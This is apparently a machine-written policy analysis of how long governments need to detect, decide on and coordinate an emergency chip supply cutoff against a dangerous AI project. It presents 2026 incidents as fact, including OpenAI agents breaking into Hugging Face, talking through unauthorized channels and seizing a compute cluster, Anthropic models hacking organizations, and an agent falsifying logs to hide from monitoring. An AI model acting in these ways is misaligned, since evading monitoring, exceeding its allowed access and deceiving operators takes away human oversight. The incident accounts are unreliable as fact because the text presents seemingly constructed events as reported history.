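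The AI system might also try to prevent detection. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical agent that gains access to a few hundred organizations over several weeks while sending falsified logs to the firm that runs it, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing. The paper also notes that people may not quickly agree that anyone has lost control, and that a capable system could encourage that disagreement by deceiving or persuading those responsible. Anthropic reported no attempt by its models to hide from their operators. But OpenAI's agents did communicate through unauthorized channels, and for weeks their operators did not understand what was happening.

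### Models the public doesn't know about

Outsiders can usually test a model only after its developer announces it. In February 2026, Anthropic was already training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, a late stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. Anthropic announced the model nearly four months before July 30, so in early April, according to O'Neill and Ghaffary's *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. That late stage was therefore underway about five to nine weeks before the public heard of the model, and Anthropic must have started the earlier stages before February.

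OpenAI's case shows that the gap can be wider. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was for internal research only, few of the company's staff used it, and OpenAI never planned to release it. Without the break-in, outsiders might never have heard of it.

A lab can use a model for its own research as soon as the model is good enough, whether or not it releases the model to customers. If the public version trails the internal one by two months and capabilities double every four months, the system outsiders can use is about 30 percent less capable on that measure than the one the lab is using for research. The gap is a bigger problem when a lab decides that a model is too dangerous to release, because that is when a government would most want to know about it.

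### How fast companies must report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report serious incidents to a public authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to report them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it commits companies that sign it to reporting serious incidents, and they can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

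| Rule | Deadline for a first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | state Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | a state oversight office |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | the European Commission's AI Office |

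In all three, the deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident, so it can shorten only the last part of the detection delay. That part was already short in the cases above. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. Anthropic took three days after finding the breaches to notify the organizations it could reach, so a 72-hour rule would have barely shortened a delay of three months or more.

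The definitions also leave gaps. The incidents SB 53 covers include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify, since it injured nobody and happened during a test. A model that makes its developer's research twice as fast is not an incident under any of the three rules.

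The closest thing to a routine report on research ability is another duty under SB 53. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. On a quarterly schedule, a dangerous development would go unreported for about six weeks on average, and for up to three months if it came just after a summary. The time needed for the assessment would add to the delay. California exempts these reports from public-records requests, so a government in Taipei or The Hague would learn of the danger only if American officials chose to pass it on.

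### Could a rival see it coming?

A foreign government that can spy on the project does not need to wait for a report. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect major powers to deter each other from racing toward superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Sabotage and supply cutoffs both require the outsider to learn about the project in time.

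The three authors think this is fairly easy. Satellites would spot a government's giant computing compound in the desert, and at most companies, they write, a spy needs only an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone to read what the staff are saying. States could also demand inspections under threat of sabotage, so they wouldn't have to rely on espionage. The authors suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting, reading a lab's code on site and reporting only whether it is building a dangerous new model, though they call this speculative.

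Satellites can show how large a data center is and when it expands, but not whether its chips are answering customers' questions or running experiments. A lab could therefore shift chips from customers to research without adding a building. Staff messages reveal much more, but someone still has to interpret them. A spy reading OpenAI's messages in late May might have seen the same warning signs as the team that noticed them and, like that team, failed to see where they led.

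The threshold is also hard to define. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which a population of AI agents designs the next generation on its own. Labs hand research over to AI gradually, so there may be no particular day on which the recursion begins. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could not rule out either a barely noticeable speed-up or one that would alarm most governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself lists surveillance of rival projects and the definition of escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which have no clear technical solution.

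One reply is that a government doesn't need to know exactly when a project crosses the line. It can choose an earlier and more visible trigger, such as the size of a data center or the share of research that agents do, and act before the situation is clear. This is a reasonable answer, but it leads to false alarms. Suppose a government gets a monthly reading on a rival project, and that a harmless project looks dangerous in 5 percent of readings. Over two years, the chance of at least one false alarm is

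1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71 percent

If the government waits for two alarming readings in a row, the chance of a false alarm drops to about 5 percent, but detection takes a month longer. This assumes that errors in different months are unrelated. If the spies have misunderstood how the lab works, they will probably make the same mistake next month, and waiting will help less.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could also argue that a saboteur needs only a strong suspicion. But they expect a voluntary pause to fail without verification, because each side would fear that the other was working in secret. A supply cutoff falls between the two cases because the first government to act can rely on its own suspicions, but it then has to persuade the other supplier countries. They may want evidence that it can't share without exposing its sources. Espionage could therefore give one government early warning without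 doing much to speed up a joint cutoff.

### What evaluators inside the labs could change

Outside evaluators with permanent access to a lab could shorten the delay more than either reporting deadlines or spies. They could test models the public doesn't know about and track the rate of progress each month. METR's visit to Anthropic lasted 11 weeks and looked back over a year. Evaluators already there, receiving data as the lab produced it, might have noticed the change within a few months of its start. It would still be statistically hard to tell a faster trend from one good model, but the evaluators could also ask researchers which tasks they no longer did themselves.

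They could also help when somebody inside has seen the evidence but not understood it. OpenAI's late-May warning stalled between the team that noticed it and the leaders who could have acted on it. An evaluator who reports to nobody at the lab and whose only job is to look for such signs might have pushed harder.

How soon outside evaluators notice a problem depends on what the lab lets them see. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety organization, to analyze only the events of July 7 to 13 in the Hugging Face incident. That period excludes the warning signs in May and the agents' takeover of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters on July 19. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report raise a similar problem. However good the company's reasons, outside governments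 have to act on the evaluators' conclusions without seeing the reasoning behind them.

If evaluators need the lab's permission before they warn a government, the detection delay still depends on the lab. A right to alert officials directly would remove the need for permission. Some tests already avoid this step because a government body runs them. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, so a government body had the evidence first.

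Embedded evaluators help least with a project that never let them in, such as a secret state program. If a company expelled them, the expulsion would at least be a same-day warning to outsiders.

### How long to allow

Two weeks is a plausible lower bound on the time it takes to notice that a cutoff is needed. It assumes a visible incident, a victim that notices, and a company that promptly traces the cause and reports it. OpenAI's announcement, for example, came ten days after the agents entered Hugging Face. Three months is a reasonable middle value. Anthropic took about that long to find its breaches, and a faster research trend needs at least about that long to show up in test scores. The upper value is 12 months, about the time between Anthropic's speed-up and METR's measurement of it. A hidden project could go undetected for longer.

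If a project's capabilities double every four months, they grow by about 8 percent in two weeks, 1.7-fold in three months and eightfold in 12 months. Any growth during the time it takes to notice the danger happens before a government has begun to decide what to do. Rising research ability is both the most likely reason for an emergency cutoff and the hardest danger to see, so noticing it probably takes between three and 12 months unless evaluators are already inside the lab.

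## How quickly do governments decide on drastic measures?

No government has yet ordered an emergency supply cutoff against a leading AI project, so any estimate of how long a government would take to decide after learning of the danger has to come from other drastic orders. The closest example is from June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models about a day after senior officials heard of a flaw in one of them.

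### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday, June 9. They were versions of the same underlying system, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with filters meant to prevent its use for hacking.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around some of those filters. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on June 11 during a call about an unrelated matter. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according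 to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Both were still online at 5:21 p.m., when Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he wrote that "until further notice" the company needed a license to export either model to any country or to share it with any foreign person anywhere. This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

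The US government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the reason for the directive. Lutnick's letter referred to the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

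Two weeks later, in a letter dated June 26, Lutnick partly reversed the order. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and exempted a list of approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, and had promised the government earlier access to future models.

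The order came about a day after Jassy's call, the shutdown took less than five hours, and the controls lasted 18 days. This is very fast, but there are several reasons not to expect a supply cutoff to go as smoothly.

Lutnick used an existing legal tool, the "is informed" letter, with which Commerce's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, can privately tell a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, according to S&P Global (2026). The bureau sent such letters to Nvidia in 2025 about chip exports to China, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes. The same tool could therefore stop chip shipments to a foreign AI project very quickly. It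 would do little against an American project, because selling chips to a data center in Texas is not an export.

Anthropic also obeyed the order, though it disputed it publicly. It faced criminal and civil penalties and wanted a settlement. A more defiant company might have kept its models online and gone to court, where it would have had a case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether letting foreigners send prompts to a model counts as exporting it, and by June 23 another company had sued on those grounds.

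The order restricted access to finished models but did not limit Anthropic's supplies, so the company kept its chips and could go on training. The order affected its research only through foreign employees, who lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks.

The government may not have decided in a day. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By then, Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of Mythos users that officials had already approved, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Kessler denied that a phone call had led to the order and said that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. It seems more plausible that officials had been considering controls for weeks and the jailbreak ended the debate than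 that they decided from scratch in 24 hours.

### Four older crises

On September 11, 2001, the first hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. and the second at 9:03. The Federal Aviation Administration's command center stopped all takeoffs nationwide at about 9:25. About 20 minutes later, after a third plane had hit the Pentagon, Ben Sliney, who was on his first day as the center's national operations manager, ordered every aircraft over the country to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had ever given such an order. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely, and airlines began flying again two days later.

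In October 1962, President Kennedy had the power to act just as quickly but took six days. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on October 14, and Kennedy saw the evidence on the morning of October 16. He and a small group of advisers argued in secret over whether to bomb the sites, invade the island or stop Soviet ships from reaching it. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on the evening of October 22, and it took effect on October 24. In a television interview that December, he said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours.

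The 2008 bank rescue took weeks because the government needed a new law. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke asked congressional leaders for help on September 18, and the Treasury soon requested $700 billion to buy troubled assets. The House rejected the bill on September 29, and the Dow Jones index fell about 7 percent that day. Four days later, the House passed an amended version and President Bush signed it. The first large payments went to banks on October 28, six weeks after Lehman's collapse.

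COVID-19 shows how long governments can hesitate when a danger grows exponentially. Wuhan's authorities reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases on December 31, 2019, and China locked the city down on January 23. Italy found its first locally transmitted case on February 21 and announced a national lockdown on March 9. Britain confirmed its first cases on January 31 but did not lock down until March 23. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2025 that locking down one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, nearly half the total.

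### Warnings and hard evidence

Each of these decisions looks much slower when counted from the first serious warning. President Bush received an intelligence briefing on August 6, 2001, about al-Qaeda's wish to attack inside the United States. In August 1962, CIA director John McCone told colleagues that he suspected the Soviets were sending missiles to Cuba. Treasury staff drafted a plan for a general bank rescue in April 2008, a month after the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly failed. Anthropic had restricted Mythos in April 2026 because it thought the model's hacking skills were too dangerous for general release.

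| Decision | First serious warning | Hard evidence | Order | Delay from warning | Delay from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing US airspace | August 6, 2001 | September 11, 8:46 a.m. | September 11, about 9:45 a.m. | 5 weeks | 1 hour |
| Controls on Anthropic's models | April 2026 | June 11 | June 12 | about 2 months | about 1 day |
| Blockade of Cuba | August 1962 | October 16 | October 22 | about 2 months | 6 days |
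| Italy's national lockdown | December 31, 2019 | February 21 | March 9 | 10 weeks | 17 days |
| US bank rescue | March 2008 | September 15 | October 3 | 6½ months | 18 days |

The median delay is six days from hard evidence and about two months from the first warning. Some warnings were vague. The August 2001 briefing, for example, did not name a date or a target that officials could have protected by grounding the airlines. The Amazon report may not count as hard evidence, since Anthropic disputed it.

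Even so, the difference between the two columns matters for AI. A government might react within days to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. But if AI research sped up, the evidence a minister saw would probably be a disputed trend line, as open to doubt as McCone's suspicions were in August, and evidence as clear as the spy-plane photographs may never arrive.

### What the fast decisions had in common

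In the 2008 financial crisis, the same officials acted faster when they already had the legal authority. On September 16, the day after Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG up to $85 billion under a Depression-era power to lend in emergencies. The broader rescue needed a vote in Congress and took another 17 days. The crisis was the same and the harm was similar, so the need for a new law accounts for most of the difference in speed. Bills that would give officials a standing power to shut down AI systems are meant to remove that need.

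It also helps if one person can decide. Sliney, Lutnick and Kennedy could each give the order themselves, whereas Paulson needed a majority in both houses of Congress. Sebhatu and colleagues (2020) found that, among the mostly rich countries of the OECD, stronger democracies were slower to adopt COVID restrictions. Kennedy still took six days, because every option risked a nuclear war and the Soviets did not yet know he had discovered their missiles.

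The decision to ground the planes was easy because the harm was visible. By 9:45 a.m. the hijackings were beyond reasonable doubt, and keeping aircraft in the air for another hour had no obvious benefit. The disruption was small compared with the danger, and Sliney could reverse the order as soon as the planes had landed. Cutting off chips to an AI company would be a harder decision if the harm were still a forecast and the company were among the most valuable in the world.

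Precedent seems to speed decisions up, though the evidence is mixed. Sebhatu and colleagues found that governments largely followed one another during the pandemic, and most OECD countries adopted similar restrictions within about two weeks in March 2020. Italy had shown that a democracy could confine its whole population, which gave other leaders an example to cite. Sliney's order had no precedent, yet it was the fastest of the five. Lutnick's had partial precedent, because Commerce had used "is informed" letters fairly regularly for chips, as Just Security points out, but never for a publicly available AI model. Having used a tool before may matter more than having used it for the same purpose.

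Five cases are too few to separate these influences statistically. The fastest decision combined existing authority, a single decision-maker, obvious harm and a low cost. An emergency cutoff of a foreign AI project would probably have the first two, at least in Washington. The harm might be obvious after an AI system had done serious damage, but the cost would almost never be low.

### Why governments wait and then act suddenly

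Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policy stays nearly still for long periods and then changes abruptly, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. They later studied yearly changes in US government spending by category. If officials responded in proportion to problems, these changes should roughly follow a bell curve. Instead, Jones and Baumgartner found many tiny changes, some enormous ones and too few moderate ones to fit the curve.

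Their explanation is that leaders can attend to only a few problems at a time, while laws, committees and interest groups resist change. Pressure builds with little visible effect until it overcomes the resistance, and then policy changes a lot at once. If this is right, governments would do little for a long time as AI capabilities steadily rose, and then do something drastic, probably after a scandal or a disaster.

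US controls on Chinese access to AI chips have followed this pattern. The October 2022 controls still let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in data centers abroad. The Commerce Department began investigating one such data-center company, Singapore-based Megaspeed, in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over a criminal inquiry, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell has demanded to know why Commerce did not act on a classified warning about the company in May 2026, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026).

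Commerce restricted remote access on November 16, 2026, 49 months after the original chip controls and about two years after the Megaspeed investigation began. It acted only about a week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal involving a former Megaspeed executive. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to that scandal. Two years may overstate the decision delay, because investigating one company is not the same as knowing how to close a loophole. But the same department, under the same secretary, had restricted Anthropic's models in a day.

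John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) adds that a crisis produces new policy only if somebody has a proposal ready when leaders start paying attention. Having a draft from April 2008 probably saved the Treasury time that September, and preparing sanctions before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine probably did the same for Western governments. Similarly, Kathleen Eisenhardt's 1989 study of eight computer companies found that the executives who decided fastest considered more alternatives than the slow ones and used more up-to-date information. They compared several options at once, so they had a fallback if the first one failed. The study was small, and a government faces opponents that a computer maker does not, but it suggests that preparation can shorten a decision without making it careless.

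Deciding quickly does have drawbacks when there has been no preparation. In a 1987 study, Gregory Herek, Irving Janis and Paul Huth examined 19 international crises that American presidents faced after the Second World War. They rated how well each administration had considered its options, sought information and tested its assumptions, and found that poorer decision-making went with worse outcomes. These findings depend on judgments about both the process and the outcome, and historians might rate some of the cases differently, but they do fit Kennedy's remark about his first 24 hours.

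### The warnings nobody acted on

All five decisions in the table are famous because a government did something drastic. People rarely compile timelines of warnings that led to nothing, so the table makes governments look faster than they are.

Counting the warnings that governments ignored could make the median delay much longer. The five delays from the first warning have a median of about two months. If we add four comparable warnings on which no government ever acted, the median becomes the longest delay in the table, six and a half months. With a fifth ignored warning, half of the governments never act, and the median is no longer a definite number. Nobody knows what share of serious warnings governments ignore, partly because it is hard to say afterwards which ones deserved a response.

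Larger datasets help a little. The International Crisis Behavior project has coded more than 400 international crises since 1918, many of them obscure, by one set of rules. But it counts an event as a crisis only if a country's leaders saw a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a higher chance of military conflict. This excludes the cases most relevant here, in which the danger was real but leaders felt no urgency.

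The Bureau of Industry and Security moved quickly in June, but it has been slower in other cases. In October 2025, four committee chairmen wrote to it about high-risk sectors, including chipmaking equipment. Nine months later, a congressman was still asking Kessler why it had not acted. The bureau had also added no one to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest such gap since 2008, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies count that S&P Global cites. Some of this inaction may have been deliberate, since Kessler told the committee that more regulation does not mean more national security. But deliberate inaction also leaves the AI project free to grow.

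### What a false alarm costs

Leaders often have a good reason to wait, because more evidence may show that the danger isn't real. Let p be the probability that it is real, and suppose another month would settle the question. Ordering a cutoff now costs C if the alarm turns out to be false, which is the damage from a month of needless shutdown. Waiting costs D if the danger is real, which is the harm done by starting a month late. Waiting is the better choice as long as

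p < C / (C + D)

If a month's delay would do as much harm as a needless shutdown, leaders should wait until they think the danger is more likely than not. If delay would do four times as much harm, they should act once they put the probability of danger at 20 percent. Faster AI progress makes delay more harmful, so it justifies acting on weaker evidence. The model assumes that one more month will settle whether the danger is real, which it often won't. When waiting brings little new information, the case for waiting is weaker than the formula implies.

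The cost C can be very large. Anthropic's revenue in May 2026 was more than $47 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). At that rate, 18 days without income would have cost it about $2.3 billion. Its actual loss was smaller because its other models stayed available. A real supply cutoff would last longer and would also hit chipmakers, cloud companies and investors, who had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Many of those losses would fall on the supplier countries, so their ministers would hear from their own industries first.

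Political incentives probably push leaders to wait longer than the formula recommends. Voters can see a shutdown and its cost, but not the catastrophe it prevented. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters reward presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, though they estimated that a dollar of preparation saves about $15 in later damage. A leader who cuts off an AI company because it might cause a catastrophe is in the same position as one who pays for flood defenses before a flood.

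The June directive may have been a false alarm. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including some from rivals, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's test. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom it shared Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Administration officials replied that the company had not taken the problem seriously. Even if the officials were wrong, the order was easy to undo, which keeps C low. A government can likewise let chip deliveries resume, though the customer may by then have looked for other suppliers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the sudden loss of Anthropic's models reportedly renewed efforts abroad to depend less on American technology.

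Easy reversal is also a drawback, because a supply cutoff needs time to take effect. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter urging Lutnick to lift the controls, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and he lifted them within three weeks. The airspace order lasted two days and the Cuban blockade less than four weeks. A chip embargo that short would probably end before the target had used up its stocks. Governments would have to keep renewing the decision for months under pressure from the companies it hurts, and could give in at any renewal.

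### A range for the decision delay

One day is a reasonable lower bound on how long a government takes to decide on a drastic measure. Deciding that quickly requires a visible incident, a single official with an existing legal power, and a measure that looks easy to reverse. The hour that Sliney needed in 2001 is too optimistic, because planes had already hit buildings when he made his decision.

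One month is a plausible middle value. It is longer than the median of six days from hard evidence to decision, since a government would probably have to decide about AI on weaker evidence than Kennedy had. It is shorter than the median of two months from first warning to decision, because the detection delay already includes some of the time it takes for a suspicion to become convincing. Selection bias means that even one month may be too short.

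The upper value is six months, roughly the time from Bear Stearns' near-failure to the bank rescue. It fits cases where leaders need a new law or the warning stays disputed. Some governments would never decide to cut off supplies.

If a project's capabilities double every four months, they grow by less than 1 percent during a one-day decision and by 19 percent during a one-month decision. A government that took three months to notice the danger and another month to decide would issue its order after capabilities had doubled, and would not yet have asked any other country to join.

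## How long does it take to bring other suppliers into a cutoff?

A government can order its own firms to stop supplying an AI project within days, but the project may be able to buy the same goods from another country. The coordination delay is the time until enough other suppliers have joined the cutoff to prevent this. It was about three weeks for the embargo on Iraq in 1990, and between 11 and 23 months for the controls on chipmaking machines that the United States began in 2022.

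### Who would have to stop

Several firms help make an AI chip. One designs it, and a foundry needs lithography machines to print the design onto silicon wafers with light. Other factories make the chip's high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one module.

| Step | Main suppliers | Effect of one holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, with AMD, Google and others (all American) | The project buys the holdout's chips |
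| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), well ahead of Samsung and Intel | Serious if the holdout is TSMC, smaller if it is a rival |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Any of the three could probably supply one project |
| Packaging | mostly TSMC | Much the same as for fabrication |
| Most advanced lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | ASML alone decides |

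A chip needs every step, so closing one step completely is enough. Within a step, however, suppliers can replace each other, so all of those able to serve the project have to join. The coordination delay is therefore

t₃ = the minimum over steps of (the maximum over suppliers in that step of the time each takes to join)

Suppose the two Korean memory makers join after one month, Micron never joins, and all the advanced foundries have joined after six months. The memory step never closes because Micron stays out, so the delay is the six months it takes to close the fabrication step. Persuading the Korean makers sooner would not shorten the delay.

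The formula is too strict if the last holdout is tiny, but a supplier with only a few percent of the market could keep a leading lab going if it sold the lab everything it made. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 3 percent of the world's AI computing stock is roughly what Elon Musk's company xAI had at the end of 2025.

When there is only one supplier, one government can be enough to cut off supply. In 2019, ASML was about to sell China its first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine when the Dutch government gave in to American pressure and stopped the deal, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML gets its lenses and mirrors from a sole supplier, the German firm Zeiss, and its light sources from Cymer in California, so the German or US government could in principle also stop production of the machines.

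However, foundries can keep using the lithography machines they already own. The supply of new machines is the easiest step to close but the furthest from the AI project, so an emergency cutoff would have to stop finished chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that stopping chip production would be simple because so few firms can do it and most are in countries traditionally allied with the United States. The small number of firms is a good reason to expect this, but the alliances are less reassuring if the dangerous project is American, because the firms' governments would then be allies of the country hosting it.

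### The chip-equipment controls of 2022 to 2024

On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. The controls could not work for long without the Netherlands and Japan, because their firms make some machines that no American company sells and compete with American firms on others. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* describes how the two governments joined the controls.

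| Date | Step | Time since the US order |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | The three governments reportedly reach a deal | 3–4 months |
| March 8, 2023 | The Dutch trade minister announces controls in a letter to parliament | 5 months |
| July 2023 | Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment take effect | 9 months |
| September 1, 2023 | The first Dutch rules take effect | 11 months |
| January 1, 2024 | Sales to China of the most advanced immersion machines end | 15 months |
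| September 2024 | The Dutch extend their rules to older immersion machines | 23 months |

The Dutch government published its decree on June 30, 2023, two months before it took effect (Mayer Brown, *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules for Production Equipment for Semiconductors*, 2023). ASML also had a license to ship two advanced models to China until the end of that year. Weeks before the license was due to expire, American officials asked the company to halt some scheduled deliveries, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Asia Times. The Dutch government then partly revoked the license, which affected "a small number of customers in China" (ASML, *Statement regarding partial revocation export license*, 2024).

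Part of the delay was legal. The US Commerce Department can restrict almost any technology on its own authority, while European Union members and Japan largely tie their controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a list of sensitive goods agreed by 42 countries. To go beyond the list, the Dutch invoked public security and human rights and notified the European Commission. The Dutch and Japanese governments also avoided naming China, probably to reduce the risk of retaliation.

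Chinese chipmakers used the time to buy immersion machines, taking 26 percent of those ASML sold in 2022, 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a congressional investigation. Immersion machines use an older kind of light than EUV machines, but a factory can still make advanced chips with them by exposing each wafer several times. When the Dutch rules ended sales of the newest models, Chinese orders for an older one, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled. In January 2024, ASML's finance chief had told investors that only "a handful" of Chinese factories would be refused that model, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024).

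*The Lithography Loophole* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) estimates that China bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone, for $5–7 billion. The institute expects China's whole fleet to be able to print the 1.6 million processor dies that Huawei wants for its AI chips this year. It wants tighter controls, so it has reason to stress the gap. But it also finds that China's output is only 1 to 2 percent of the American-led chip industry's, so the controls had some effect even though they came late.

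Chinese demand for equipment had been rising for years, so not all of the buying was a response to the delay. But CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* finds it most likely that Chinese firms bought early to get ahead of expected restrictions. In July 2024, ASML's chief executive said customers in China were struggling to absorb all the machines they had bought.

Suppliers outside a cutoff can also increase their sales to its targets. Between 2022 and 2024, the three big American toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies already on US restriction lists fell by 56 percent, according to the House Select Committee, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to them more than tripled. In 2024, the Americans sold these companies $786 million worth of equipment, and the other two sold them $4.2 billion worth. The Dutch and Japanese firms' sales were generally legal, because most American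 restrictions did not apply to them.

The MATCH Act, which members of Congress introduced on April 2, 2026, would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, mentions a possible extension of 90 days. After that, Washington would apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports that the Dutch government calls applying US rules to ASML in this way unacceptable between partners. On November 25, the Dutch foreign minister said in Beijing that he aimed to keep the bill from passing. Although the bill is meant to hurry allies, it would allow them five to eight months, and Congress had not passed it nearly eight months after its introduction.

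### The embargo on Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. The United States banned trade with Iraq and froze its assets the same day. On August 6, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 661, which required every member state to stop nearly all trade with Iraq. Thirteen Council members voted for it, including the Soviet Union and China, while Cuba and Yemen abstained. Turkey and Saudi Arabia soon closed the pipelines that carried most of Iraq's oil exports.

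Ships could still try to run the embargo, so on August 25 the council adopted Resolution 665, which authorized navies to stop and inspect them. A month later, Resolution 670 extended the embargo to air traffic. The coordination delay was four days for the legal obligation and 23 days for the power to enforce it at sea. In December, CIA director William Webster told Congress that the embargo had cut off more than 90 percent of Iraq's imports and 97 percent of its exports. Iraq still occupied Kuwait when the US-led coalition attacked in January 1991.

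Joining the embargo was expensive, as oil prices roughly doubled by October. Governments joined anyway because one country had visibly taken over another, and because a single vote bound them all at once. In the chip case, by contrast, each ally had to write its own rules for a danger that was still years away.

The Security Council would find it much harder to act against an AI project, because the leading projects are in the United States and China, which can both veto its resolutions. The UN Charter requires a member to abstain from some votes on disputes it is party to, but not from votes on mandatory sanctions. The four-day precedent is therefore useful only if the project's home government agrees to the cutoff or has neither a veto nor a protector with one.

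### What gets through anyway

Some goods still reach the target through smugglers, resellers or rented computers even after every supplier state has joined. The best measurements come from the controls on AI chips for China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

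Epoch reached this figure in two ways. One method adds up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, then corrects for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by what each probably sells. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a similarly wide range.

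If a third of a country's compute is smuggled, its total is 1.5 times what it would be without smuggling. A project whose compute doubles every six months grows by that factor in about three and a half months. This is a real loss for the countries imposing the controls, but most of the embargo's effect remains.

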